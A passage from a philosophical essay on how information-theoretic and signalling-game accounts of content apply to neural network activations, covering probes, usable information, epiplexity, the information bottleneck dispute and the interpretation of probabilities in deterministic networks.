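
All these accounts begin with a list of states. In a model, the modeller supplies the list, but in nature it is unclear whether a leopard and a cheetah are two states or one. Vervets sometimes give the leopard call when they see a cheetah. If the two cats are different states, the monkeys are not at a separating equilibrium and the call may be false. If both count as "large cat", the call may be true every time. Birch calls this the partition problem and admits that he has no solution.

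Functional content also depends on the partition. If we treat S1 and S2 in the three-state example as a single state, A1's average payoff in that state is 5.5, the baseline is still 4, and the functional content of M1 is the combined state. M1 is now always true, although the sender and receiver behave exactly as before.

Artiga separates the problem of how many states there are from the problem of what they are. A model with three predator states could be about eagles, leopards and snakes, or equally about feathers, spotted fur and fake snakeskin.

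He then poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks such models show that meaning is a kind of information. If the modeller is free to choose the states, what a monkey's call means depends on the modeller, which is hard to accept if the meaning is supposed to explain what other monkeys do. If some principle determines the states, such as a requirement that they affect the receiver's survival, then that principle already supplies most of a theory of meaning.

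The second option is less damaging for Shea and colleagues than for Skyrms, because they never tried to derive functional content from information alone. Artiga says his main arguments are not directed at functional content, though he thinks it may share some of the difficulties. Birch suggests that two states should count as one if every act has the same payoff in both. He worries that in nature almost any small difference between situations affects payoffs a little, so the proposal would produce far too many states.

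### Layers as players

Skyrms thought signalling also happens inside organisms, and described thinking as signals running around a complicated network. We can try applying this idea to an artificial network by treating an earlier layer as the sender and a later one as the receiver. The works above do not propose this, and the calculations for the dog unit below extend theirs.

Several studies from 2025 use machine-learning systems in signalling games, but the sender and receiver are separate agents. In *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing*, one neural network draws images as the sender, another chooses acts as the receiver, and the two learn independently. In *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, the sender encodes a picture in a fixed number of symbols and the receiver tries to reconstruct the picture. In *Successful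 Misunderstandings*, the agents always receive the same reward, but the sender never learns which act the receiver performed.

The layers of one network have more in common than any of these agents. Developers train them together to reduce a single loss function, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For the dog unit, the game looks like this:

| In Lewis's game | In the network |
|---|---|
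| State | What the image shows |
| Message | Whether the dog unit fires |
| Act | The label that the later layers produce |
| Payoff | How low the loss is |

Because there is only one loss, the players' interests coincide. No layer can gain by deceiving another, so we can ignore the part of the recipe that compares two players' payoffs. Errors are still possible. In Lewis's game the sender always sees the true state, but Planer and Godfrey-Smith discuss a sensory system that cannot tell nutritious flies from harmless specks. Its signal carries the information "fly or speck", but the response succeeds only if there is a fly.

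Suppose likewise that the early layers can't separate the 10 wolves that set off the dog unit from dogs. The network labels images as "dog" or "not dog" and scores 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Without the unit's signal, the later layers would do best by labelling every image "not dog", which is right for 80% of the images, so the baseline is 0.8. When the unit fires, they label the image "dog", which scores above the baseline if the image shows a dog and below it if it shows a wolf.

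If the task had been to separate dogs and wolves from everything else, the baseline would have been 0.75, and the response to firing would have beaten it for both animals. The unit's firing therefore has different functional content in the two tasks, although its informational content is the same:

| The image shows | Informational content of firing | Functional content, task "dog" | Functional content, task "dog or wolf" |
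|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| a wolf | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| something else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Firing at a wolf is a mistake in the first task but not in the second. None of the informational accounts considered so far gave this result without some restriction on the candidates.

Functional content also depends on our choice of states. If we replaced "dog" and "wolf" with "image with a dog-like pattern", the response to firing would succeed in that state 95% of the time. It would beat the baseline, and the firing would never be false. However, Birch's suggestion about payoffs excludes this state, because the same answer earns 1 for some images with the pattern and 0 for others. His worry about having too many states doesn't arise either, since the score depends only on the label people gave the image and the label the network produces. The remaining states are "labelled as a dog"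 and "not labelled as a dog". This partition is principled, but it comes from the people who labelled the images. If they had labelled some foxes as dogs, the content would include those foxes.

The same rule has a less welcome result for a language model that learns only to predict text. Its loss depends on which token comes next and on the probability it gave that token. If states with the same payoffs count as one, the states are possible next tokens, and no activation in the model can have the functional content that a dog is present. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that later training can change what counts as success. For example, when developers train a chatbot to give accurate answers, its success depends on how the world is, and its internal states persist because they carry information about the world. They also argue, more tentatively, that text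 prediction may sometimes be enough, as when a model predicts legal moves in a board game and comes to track the position on the board. To count positions as states, we would have to reject Birch's rule, because two positions that lead to the same next move have the same payoffs.

### Where the comparison strains

Planer and Godfrey-Smith warn that a series of causes inside one system is not enough to make a sender and a receiver. Neurons pass messages on, but they also combine signals and create new patterns of activity, as do the units in a network. *The flow of information in signaling games* extends the sender-receiver model to chains and networks of signals, so a middle layer can be both a receiver and a sender. But in a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers read, and that total doesn't record which earlier layer "sent" a particular part of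 the vector.

It is also unclear what counts as one message. If a message is a layer's exact activation vector, almost every input has its own message, which the network sends only when that input is present. By Shea and colleagues' recipe, the message then has that input as its functional content, or has no functional content if the network did badly on the input, so it can never be false.

Treating the dog unit's firing as the message avoids this, but the later layers respond to the other units as well. Suppose a second unit detects the 10 wolves and makes the later layers answer "not dog" despite the first unit's firing. The recipe as written uses the average response to firing, which is "dog" 95% of the time, so the functional content is still "dog". But the network now gives the right answer for the wolves too, so if we use its actual response in each state, both states beat the baseline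 and the content becomes "dog or wolf". The choice between these methods matters a great deal when hundreds of units are active at once, but Lewis's game doesn't require it, because its receiver has no other source of information about the state.

We could instead treat the vector as a message with many parts, like a sentence. A signal is compositional if the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of its parts. LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, argues that syntax alone can't make signals in these games compositional, because that depends on how the receiver uses their structure. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, similarly argues that the distance between two activation vectors in a language model can represent a relation between two things only if some operation in the network uses that distance. Attention heads, which compare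 vectors at different positions in a text, do use it. So to divide a vector into messages, we have to study the layers that read it.

The last difficulty is that functional content, as Shea and colleagues define it, requires an equilibrium, which a trained network may not have reached. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. If it reached a point where no small adjustment helped, neither layer could improve by changing a little on its own. That would be a local version of a Nash equilibrium, although a large change might still help. In practice, developers often stop training while the loss is still falling. Informational content does not require an equilibrium, and Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe models in which senders and receivers with opposed preferences keep using informative signals without ever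 reaching one.

The requirement seems stricter than necessary. Skyrms and Barrett observe that one signal can reliably benefit both players while the rest of the system is far from equilibrium. For the dog unit, it would be enough for training to maintain the response to its firing. We could test this by slightly weakening the connections through which the firing leads to the answer "dog" and then continuing training. If training restored them because the answer is correct for dogs, that would be evidence that the unit has the functional content "dog", even if the loss were still falling elsewhere.

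## Reader-relative accounts: information as what a limited decoder can extract

In a signalling game, the receiver matters because its acts succeed or fail. Machine learning researchers bring in a receiver for a more basic reason. On Shannon's measure, which ignores the receiver, no layer of a network can carry more information about the world than the network's input does, so deep processing seems to gain nothing. They therefore measure how much information a receiver with limited powers could extract.

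### The data processing inequality

Let W be some fact about the world, X an input, and Z the activation vector that a layer computes from X. The data processing inequality states that

I(W;Z) ≤ I(W;X)

To prove it, we split the information that X and Z together carry about W in two ways:

I(W;X,Z) = I(W;X) + I(W;Z|X) = I(W;Z) + I(W;X|Z)

The term I(W;Z|X) is zero, because the input already determines the activations. The term I(W;X|Z) can't be negative, so I(W;Z) can't exceed I(W;X).

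Suppose the pixels of each of our 1,000 images determine whether it shows a dog. The pixels then carry 0.72 bits about this, which is the full uncertainty. The dog unit carries 0.59 bits, so by this measure the layers before it have only lost information. A layer that gives every input its own vector neither gains nor loses information, since we could recover the input from the vector.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew the consequences for probes. They studied BERT, a language model that computes a vector for each word in a sentence, and argued that a probe estimates the mutual information between these vectors and a property such as part of speech. If H_q(T|R) is the probe's average surprisal at the correct label T, given the vector R, then

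I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

The better the probe predicts, the closer the right-hand side comes to the true value. Many researchers preferred simple probes because a complex one might learn the task by itself instead of finding the answer in the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues replied that this measure does not distinguish learning the task from finding the answer, so one should always use the most accurate probe available.

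They then assumed that no two sentences produce the same vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a similar result for a different kind of language model. If so, BERT's vectors carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves, so a perfect probe would reveal something about the language but nothing about BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with those of fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of the sentence. BERT's vectors can't carry less information than the word alone, but in six of eleven languages, the estimates of information about part of speech were lower for BERT because the probes had too little training data to find everything. For grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in every language, but by at most about 12%. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should instead work out how to measure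 how easily information can be extracted.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure of the information a computationally limited reader can extract in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but a reader who can't decrypt them learns almost nothing about those plans.

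Xu and colleagues represent the reader by a set V of functions, such as all linear classifiers. Each function takes a signal and assigns a probability to every possible value of the variable Y. The reader's remaining uncertainty about Y is the lowest average surprisal that any function in V can reach or approach:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with having no signal, written ∅:

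I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

V-information is never negative, because the reader must be able to ignore the signal. If V contains every possible function, it equals Shannon's mutual information.

For example, suppose that units A and B are each on half the time, independently of each other. Let the label Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. Together the units determine Y, so they carry 1 bit of mutual information about it.

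A linear reader computes a score s = aA + bB + c and gives Y = 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). When Y is 0, the two possible scores are c and a + b + c. When Y is 1, they are a + c and b + c. Both pairs have the same average, m. Because surprisal is a convex function of the score, the reader's average surprisal is at least

½ [log₂(1 + eᵐ) + log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ)]

This has a minimum of 1 bit, at m = 0. The reader can do no better than give Y = 1 a probability of one half every time, so the usable information is 0.

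Now add a unit C that comes on only when A and B are both on:

| A | B | C | A + B − 2C | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A linear reader of all three units can now bring its uncertainty as close to zero as we like, so the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information was 1 bit all along. Computing C created usable information by doing a step the reader couldn't do.

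The zero depends on exactly what we let the reader do. Suppose it draws a straight line separating the case where both units are off from the other three, and then gives the correct probability that Y = 1 on each side, which is 0 when both units are off and 2/3 otherwise. This reader gets 0.31 bits about Y from A and B, although it too uses only one linear boundary.

Xu and colleagues say that results like these invalidate the data processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues reply in *Data Checklist* (2024) that processing only makes existing information more usable. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information and remains true, but it does not limit usable information, which is a different quantity.

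This explains how the layers before the dog unit help. A linear reader would presumably get little information about dogs from the pixels, but it gets the full 0.59 bits from the unit, because it has to learn only two probabilities to read a single on-off signal. For the same reason, it also gets the full 0.54 bits about "dog or wolf", so specifying a reader does not solve the disjunction problem for a single unit like this one.

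### What the probe contributes

Usable information is defined for a whole population of cases, whereas real probes learn from a finite sample and may memorise it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a part-of-speech label drawn at random and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might count as a past-tense verb wherever it occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising which word has which. They called the difference between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones its selectivity. These are their results, in per cent, for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

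| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes did equally well on the real task, but the large one could memorise almost anything. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than the first, at 96.6%, but higher selectivity, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer's small accuracy advantage might arise because it makes the word easier to identify.

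Pimentel and colleagues objected to penalising probes for memorising words, which they considered part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its probe, which prompts the model, scored 74.48% on random labels, although other tests suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, controlled for word identity directly. They trained one probe on a layer's vector together with a vector for the word alone, and another on the word's vector padded with zeros. The difference between the two probes' performance is an estimate of the usable information that the layer adds to the word. If a layer encoded part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love", a probe on that layer alone would do worse than a probe on the word alone,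 because most words are unambiguous. Conditional probing would still measure what the layer adds.

In ELMo, plain comparison gave 0.20 bits about part of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss between the layers therefore concerned information that the word alone already supplied. In the 12-layer model RoBERTa, information that the word alone did not supply lasted into much deeper layers than the plain comparison suggested.

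Hewitt and colleagues argued that probes should not estimate mutual information. A code that gives each sentence its own whole number has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do, but is plainly less useful. They treated the choice of probe family V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property.

Researchers still use later versions of these controls. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with probes trained on shuffled labels, on randomly compressed activations, and on the words of the text alone. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) checks that accuracy collapses when the activations are replaced with random vectors. Such controls guard against false successes, but failures are also hard to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable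 at that point in the network. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) proposes a threshold for deciding when such a failure is informative.

A more recent practice is to use a second language model as the reader and have it describe activations in words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this practice with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 as both the model under study and the reader, a reader trained to interpret activations answered 64% correctly on average. The same model also scored 64% when given only the original text and no activations. Li and colleagues could reconstruct enough of the text from the activations to match the trained reader on most of the tasks. When the reader had factual information that the other model lacked, it often based its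 answers on that information. Neuroscientists face a similar question about how much their decoders contribute when they read brain recordings.

### Epiplexity

To measure usable information, we must choose a variable to predict. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a measure called epiplexity that doesn't require this choice. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract from data.

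Take all programs P that can compute the probability of data X within a time limit T, and find the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once we have the program. The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, and the second term for P* is the time-bounded entropy of X. Random digits have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every sequence the same probability. A repeating pattern has little of either. We can roughly estimate epiplexity by training a network on the data and taking the area under its loss curve above the final loss.

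Finzi and colleagues use these measures to resolve three apparent paradoxes. In one, Shannon's theory implies that deterministic processing can't create information, yet AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess from the rules alone, and its weights take up megabytes. Finzi and colleagues answer that a learner with limited time who has the rules still lacks the results of running them for thousands of hours. They tested this with cellular automata, rows of cells that repeatedly update based on their own state and their neighbours' states. A language model had to predict the row after 48 updates. It quickly mastered rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving slowly on rule 54. The programs for the three rules were nearly identical, but rule 15 produced data with little information, rule 30 produced only randomness, and rule 54 produced a good deal of structure.

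Another paradox is that the order in which we predict the parts of some data can affect what a model learns, but doesn't change the data's total Shannon information. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats. One gave the moves first and then the final board position, which follows from them. The other gave the position first, so the model had to work out moves that could lead to it. The second format was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from it were better at judging which player was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

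The last paradox concerns the idea that a model trained to predict data can learn only what the process that generated the data contains. A mystery writer can choose the culprit first, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to infer it from the clues. In an experiment, a simple program generated sequences from a table of probabilities, part of which was hidden from the model. The model learned to estimate the hidden part from the sequence so far, which the program never did.

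A more powerful learner may find less structure. Finzi and colleagues let a model write out the intermediate steps of rule 54. With enough computing power, it found a short solution, probably simulating the rule directly, and epiplexity fell abruptly. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) similarly notes that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can collapse if the learner has the simulator's code.

Epiplexity explains why a network can gain from data that contain nothing new on Shannon's measure. But like entropy, it is limited as an account of content because it is only an amount. A network can learn about completely different things from two datasets with the same epiplexity.

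### Subjective or relational

Dretske wanted information to exist whether or not anyone could recognize it. On his account, an opponent's encrypted message carries information about the opponent's plans even if nobody ever decrypts it. Reader-relative accounts seem to give this up, but whether they do depends on which facts about the reader they use.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) distinguish two measures of information. One depends only on the observer's beliefs. Suppose someone wrongly believes that two independent fair coins match two thirds of the time. Seeing one coin then reduces their uncertainty about the other from 1 bit to 0.92, so the first coin carries 0.08 bits about the second. This measure is subjective, and Pimentel and Cotterell quote the cognitive scientists Gallistel and King, who called that subjectivity "deeply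 unsettling".

The other measure averages the person's surprisal over what actually happens. Since the coins match only half the time, the average surprisal is 1.08 bits, which is 0.08 bits higher than if the person had not seen the first coin. This measure takes the reader's beliefs into account, but whether those beliefs help depends on the facts. Pimentel and Cotterell used it for probes with limited training data and found that with very little data, BERT's vectors could make prediction worse.

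Usable information depends on the reader's abilities and the true probabilities, not on anyone's current beliefs. It is zero for the two coins, whichever reader we choose. Usable information is relational in the same way as a person's ability to climb a step, which depends on the length of their legs but not on anyone's opinion or on whether they ever try. Dretske's own definition was already relative to what the receiver knows.

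*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh 2026), a study of over six million listings on the online marketplace Etsy, illustrates this relativity. Listings written after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more information that a language model could use to predict whether an AI agent would select the product. The study found little or no change for human readers. The comparison is imperfect because the human measure concerned people's own choices rather than the agent's, but both results are facts about the listings and their readers, and someone could be wrong about them.

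Dretske's view is compatible with reader-relative accounts. If a signal and a variable are independent, no reader can extract anything about one from the other, so usable information requires some dependence between them. One could say that natural information exists without readers, and that usable information measures how much of it a given reader can extract. This fits Chater's view that processing makes information usable. But the amount of usable information an activation carries is defined only relative to a reader. If content also depended on the reader, the activation's content would change whenever we picked a better probe.

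### The next layer as a reader

The definition is difficult to apply to the network's next layer, which might seem to be the right reader because researchers don't have to choose it and it affects what the network does. V is a set of functions that assign probabilities to a variable, while the next layer is a single function that outputs another vector. To find out how much that vector reveals about dogs, we need a further reader. The sequence of readers ends at the network's output, which assigns a probability to "dog" in an image classifier but to the next token in a language model.

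To see what processing gains, we have to keep the reader's decoding ability the same from layer to layer, as we do with a linear probe. If the reader were instead everything that comes after a given layer, it would compute the same output from the first layer's activations as from the tenth's. Measured by that output, every layer would be equally informative, and processing would again seem to gain nothing.

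A compromise is to let V contain every layer of the same form as the next one, with any weights. This measures what such a layer could learn to read, which may be more than the actual layer reads. Hewitt and colleagues mention a closer approximation by Cao and colleagues, who built their probes from the network's own weights. Even so, the relevant reader may be a later layer. In the exclusive-or example, a linear reader gets no information about the label from A and B, but a layer that computes C makes the label available to the layer after it.

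Evidence suggests that linear probes are often poor substitutes for the network's own decoding of its activations. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which components of two language models contributed to a probe's score and which to the model's output. Removing components that contributed only to the probe's score usually left the output unchanged, while removing those that contributed only to the output usually changed it and had little effect on the probe. Some components contributed to both, so the probe and the model relied partly on the same information. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) accordingly distinguishes the information available in a model's state from the information its output uses.

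## Where the probabilities come from in a deterministic network

Every measure of information so far needs probabilities, and for the dog unit we took them from an invented set of 1,000 images. A trained network does not obviously supply any. Once training has fixed the weights, the same image always produces the same activations, so the chance that the dog unit fires on a given image is either 0 or 1. The unit fires on 95% of the dog images because it always fires on 190 of the 200 and never on the other 10.

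Since the input X settles the layer's activations T, no uncertainty about T remains once we know X:

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T) − 0 = H(T)

The only uncertainty about the layer is therefore about which input it received. But varying the input is not enough to give a probability such as 0.95. If every image produces a slightly different activation, the exact activation identifies the image, and the probability of a dog is again 0 or 1. We got 0.95 by also grouping the activations into "fires" and "silent". The alternative is to add noise, so that one activation could have come from several images.

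### Infinite or constant

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, describe what happens without noise or a coarse description. If the inputs vary continuously and each unit applies a smooth, strictly increasing function such as tanh (an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1), the mutual information between the input and any layer is infinite for almost all choices of weights. The same holds for functions that stretch and squeeze distances only within fixed limits.

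Suppose a unit outputs its input unchanged, and the input is a real number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first decimal digit of the activation gives log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about the input. Each further digit gives the same amount, and a real number has infinitely many digits, so the activation carries infinite information about the input.

In the second case, the input comes from a finite list of n equally likely items, so the mutual information can't exceed log₂ n bits. With strictly increasing activation functions, almost all choices of weights give each item its own activation vector, much as a language model gives each prompt its own. The mutual information is then exactly log₂ n bits at every layer. This is true of both trained networks and networks with random weights, so the mutual information isn't evidence of what a network has learned.

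The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which AlexNet uses, is a partial exception because different inputs can all give it an output of zero.

### The information bottleneck dispute

These results matter for a theory that made mutual information the key to how networks learn. In 1999, Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed that a good summary T of an input X keeps what is relevant to a label Y and discards the rest. The best summary minimises

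I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where a larger β puts more weight on keeping relevant information. They called this the information bottleneck. If the layers of a network worked this way, they would lose information roughly as Dretske thought recognition requires.

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small tanh networks to sort all 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes, using layers that narrowed from 10 units to 2. To calculate mutual information, they divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin the activation fell in. They reported that, on average over 50 runs, the layers first gained information about the label, then lost information about the input for most of the training. They attributed this compression phase to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights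 using small random batches of examples. They believed that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep networks.

In a deterministic system, randomly reshuffling the input patterns leaves the mutual information unchanged, so mutual information can't distinguish a simple rule from a very complicated one. One proposed remedy is to treat the outputs as slightly noisy.

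Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result, but the compression phase disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers. A model with one input, one weight and one tanh unit shows why. When the weight is small, all the activations lie near zero and fall in a few bins. As the weight grows, they spread over more bins, so the binned information rises. When the weight is very large, almost every input pushes the unit close to −1 or 1, leaving only about 1 bit. Weights usually grow during training, so the information seems to rise and then fall. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading out as the weights grow.

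Saxe and colleagues also found compression when they trained on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause it. Some of their networks compressed and still overfitted, while others generalised well without compressing. In a linear network with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, information about the irrelevant inputs eventually fell, although the total did not. This is closer to what Dretske had in mind than the original compression phase, but it happened while the network was learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards.

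According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) in *Information Bottleneck*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on a public review site that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and produced a ReLU network that showed both phases. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusted the bins to the activations and found compression in networks with some activation functions that, unlike tanh, are not bounded on both sides. ReLU networks, however, showed no distinct phases on average.

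Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explained why the binned figures fell even though the true mutual information in these tanh networks is constant. Training brings the activation vectors for inputs of the same class closer together, so more of them share a bin, which lowers the binned figure.

To test this, Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every hidden unit, which makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. In the network from the original experiment, the mutual information rose as the activation vectors spread out and fell as they gathered into clusters. Constraining the weights to prevent tight clusters removed the compression, and test accuracy was 98% with the constraint and 97% without it. In a separate network for handwritten digits, they sorted each unit's activations into two bins,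 and nearly all of 10,000 images still had their own pattern of bins in every layer. But in the deeper layers, images of the same digit were clearly closer together than images of different digits.

Later work supports this explanation. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) links the compression phase to a shrinking spread within each class. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose units take only two values, so that the mutual information is finite, and concludes that compression does not necessarily indicate better generalisation.

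Even reaching the bottleneck's optimum would not be enough to give a network interesting content. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, consider tasks in which each input has exactly one correct label. One optimal summary then copies the label with some fixed probability and otherwise outputs zero. Changing that probability gives an optimal summary for every degree of compression, up to a complete copy of the label. Under the theory, a unit that randomly outputs zero instead of the label would therefore be an ideal representation.

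### What the remedies change

Adding noise turns the network into a slightly different one. For handwritten digits, Goldfeld and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 left the average number of errors at 50, while a standard deviation of 0.5 raised it to about 2,200. A network with a little noise is therefore a reasonable approximation to the original, but the amount of information depends on how much noise we add.

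The amount of information can also depend on differences that don't affect the network's output. Saxe and colleagues describe a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. If we make the first weight ten times larger and the second ten times smaller, the output stays the same. Suppose the input follows a normal distribution with variance 1, the first weight is 1, and we imagine noise of variance 1 between the two steps. The middle value then carries 0.5 bits about the input before the change and 3.3 bits after it. The second network would be more accurate if the noise were really there, but when the noise exists only in our calculation, the 2.8-bit difference doesn't affect the output.

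Adding noise makes mutual information informative about a network, but it creates a problem for Dretske's strict account. Goldfeld and colleagues used normally distributed noise, which causes the same problem as the errors in Suppes's gauge. With this noise, any image could make the dog unit fire, so its firing carries no information in Dretske's sense.

Binning the activations changes what is measured without changing the network. Binned mutual information is a poor estimate of the information the exact activations carry, but it correctly measures how much someone learns about the input from being told the bins. "The dog unit fires" means that the unit's activation falls in a particular bin, and the unit's 0.59 bits about dogs are real information about images in the set. However, the network may treat activations in the same bin differently.

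Lorenzen and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks that rounded each activation to one of 256 values and passed the rounded value on to the next layer. Because the coarseness was part of the network, they could calculate the mutual information exactly. Their results showed that both sides of the dispute were partly right. With tanh, compression appeared in the last hidden layer and the output layer, while with ReLU, on the same 4,096 patterns, it appeared only in the output layer.

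In wider networks for recognising digits, however, the information stayed at its maximum in every layer except the last. This is unsurprising because even two units with 256 values each have 65,536 joint states, sixteen times the number of patterns in the original task. Transformers also have residual connections, which maintain the running total that later layers read. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that these connections tend to inhibit the compression of information.

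### Exact activations have probability zero

If activations are real numbers that vary continuously, any exact value has probability zero, like any single point on the dartboard. The usual definition of conditional probability then breaks down:

P(dog | activation = 3) = P(dog and activation = 3) / P(activation = 3) = 0/0

The standard way around this is to calculate the probability of a dog within a narrow range of activations around 3, then let the range shrink. Usually the probability converges to a single value. But suppose the activations for the 190 dogs are spread evenly between 2 and 4, and those for the 10 wolves between 2 and 3, treating both as continuous. Only dogs have activations just above 3, so ranges going up from 3 give a probability of 1. Ranges that end at 3 give about 0.90, and ranges centred on 3 give 0.95. On the strict account, whether an activation of exactly 3 carries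 the information "dog" would depend on which kind of range we chose.

More generally, we could change the conditional probability at any single value without changing the probability of any event that has a nonzero probability. So a conditional probability of 1 can't be a fact about one exact activation unless something else, such as a law, fixes it.

Real computers round activations, so each value that occurs can have a probability above zero, and dividing by that probability makes sense. Rounding also makes the mutual information finite. But if the layer still gives each input its own vector, the strict account again implies that the vector carries every fact about the input.

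A defender of Dretske could instead use the version of his account based on laws, and require that no possible input without a dog makes the unit fire. In a deterministic network, this condition is precise and independent of how common wolves are, but it depends on which inputs count as possible. If every arrangement of pixels counts, including patterns nobody will ever photograph, the unit probably carries very little information about animals.

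### Frequencies, propensities and degrees of belief

A probability such as 0.95 could be a frequency, a physical tendency or a degree of belief.

On the frequency interpretation, the probability of a dog given that the unit fires is the proportion of dogs among the images in some population that make it fire. We can measure this by counting, even though the network is deterministic. But a frequency can be accidental, as the coincidence of plastic and spheres showed. Stegmann also describes learning from a single event, as when a rat eats a new food once, falls ill, and avoids that food afterwards. Researchers describe such cues as carrying information, even though one pairing is too few to establish a correlation. Language models constantly receive long prompts that occur only once, and the frequency of any fact about such a prompt, given its exact activation vector, is 0 or 1.

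A propensity is a physical tendency, such as a radioactive atom's tendency to decay within an hour. Propensities apply to single events, but Stegmann points out that they run from cause to effect. An eagle may tend to cause an alarm call, for example. Theories of information usually need the probability of the cause given the effect, and an alarm call has no tendency to cause the eagle that prompted it. The dog unit's firing also has no tendency to put a dog in the photograph. Even in the forward direction, the image's tendency to make the unit fire is 0 or 1.

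We could instead assign propensities to the whole arrangement that supplies the images, for example a camera at a farm gate where dogs and wolves turn up with certain physical probabilities. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability we need:

P(dog | fires) = P(fires | dog) × P(dog) / P(fires)

This seems like a good answer for the camera at the gate. But P(dog) now depends on the farm and its surroundings, and the same network could be connected to many other cameras.

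The subjective interpretation treats probabilities as someone's degrees of belief. It applies to events that occur once, and it is compatible with determinism, because a person can be unsure which image the network received even though the image determines the activation. But informational theories were supposed to explain how states such as beliefs get their content, so they can't take degrees of belief for granted. Stegmann also finds it unclear how subjective probabilities fit the naturalistic aims of these theories. And if two people disagree about how common wolves are, the same firing carries different information for each of them. We could require their beliefs to match the actual frequencies, but then we would again have to decide which population to count.

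Determinism alone doesn't rule out objective probabilities. A tossed coin's initial speed and spin determine how it lands. We can still confidently say that the chance of heads is one half, because a fast-spinning coin lands heads about half the time for almost any smooth distribution of starting speeds. The probabilities for the dog unit, however, depend heavily on which distribution of inputs we assume.

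### The reference class problem

The dog unit's probabilities depend on the reference class, the population over which we take them. Suppose that the unit always fires on 95% of dogs, 20% of wolves and nothing else, and that we change only the mix of images. Each collection below has 1,000 images, including 200 dogs:

| Wolves | Other images | Images on which the unit fires | P(dog given firing) | Mutual information about "dog" (bits) |
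|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 190 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 750 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 500 | 300 | 290 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

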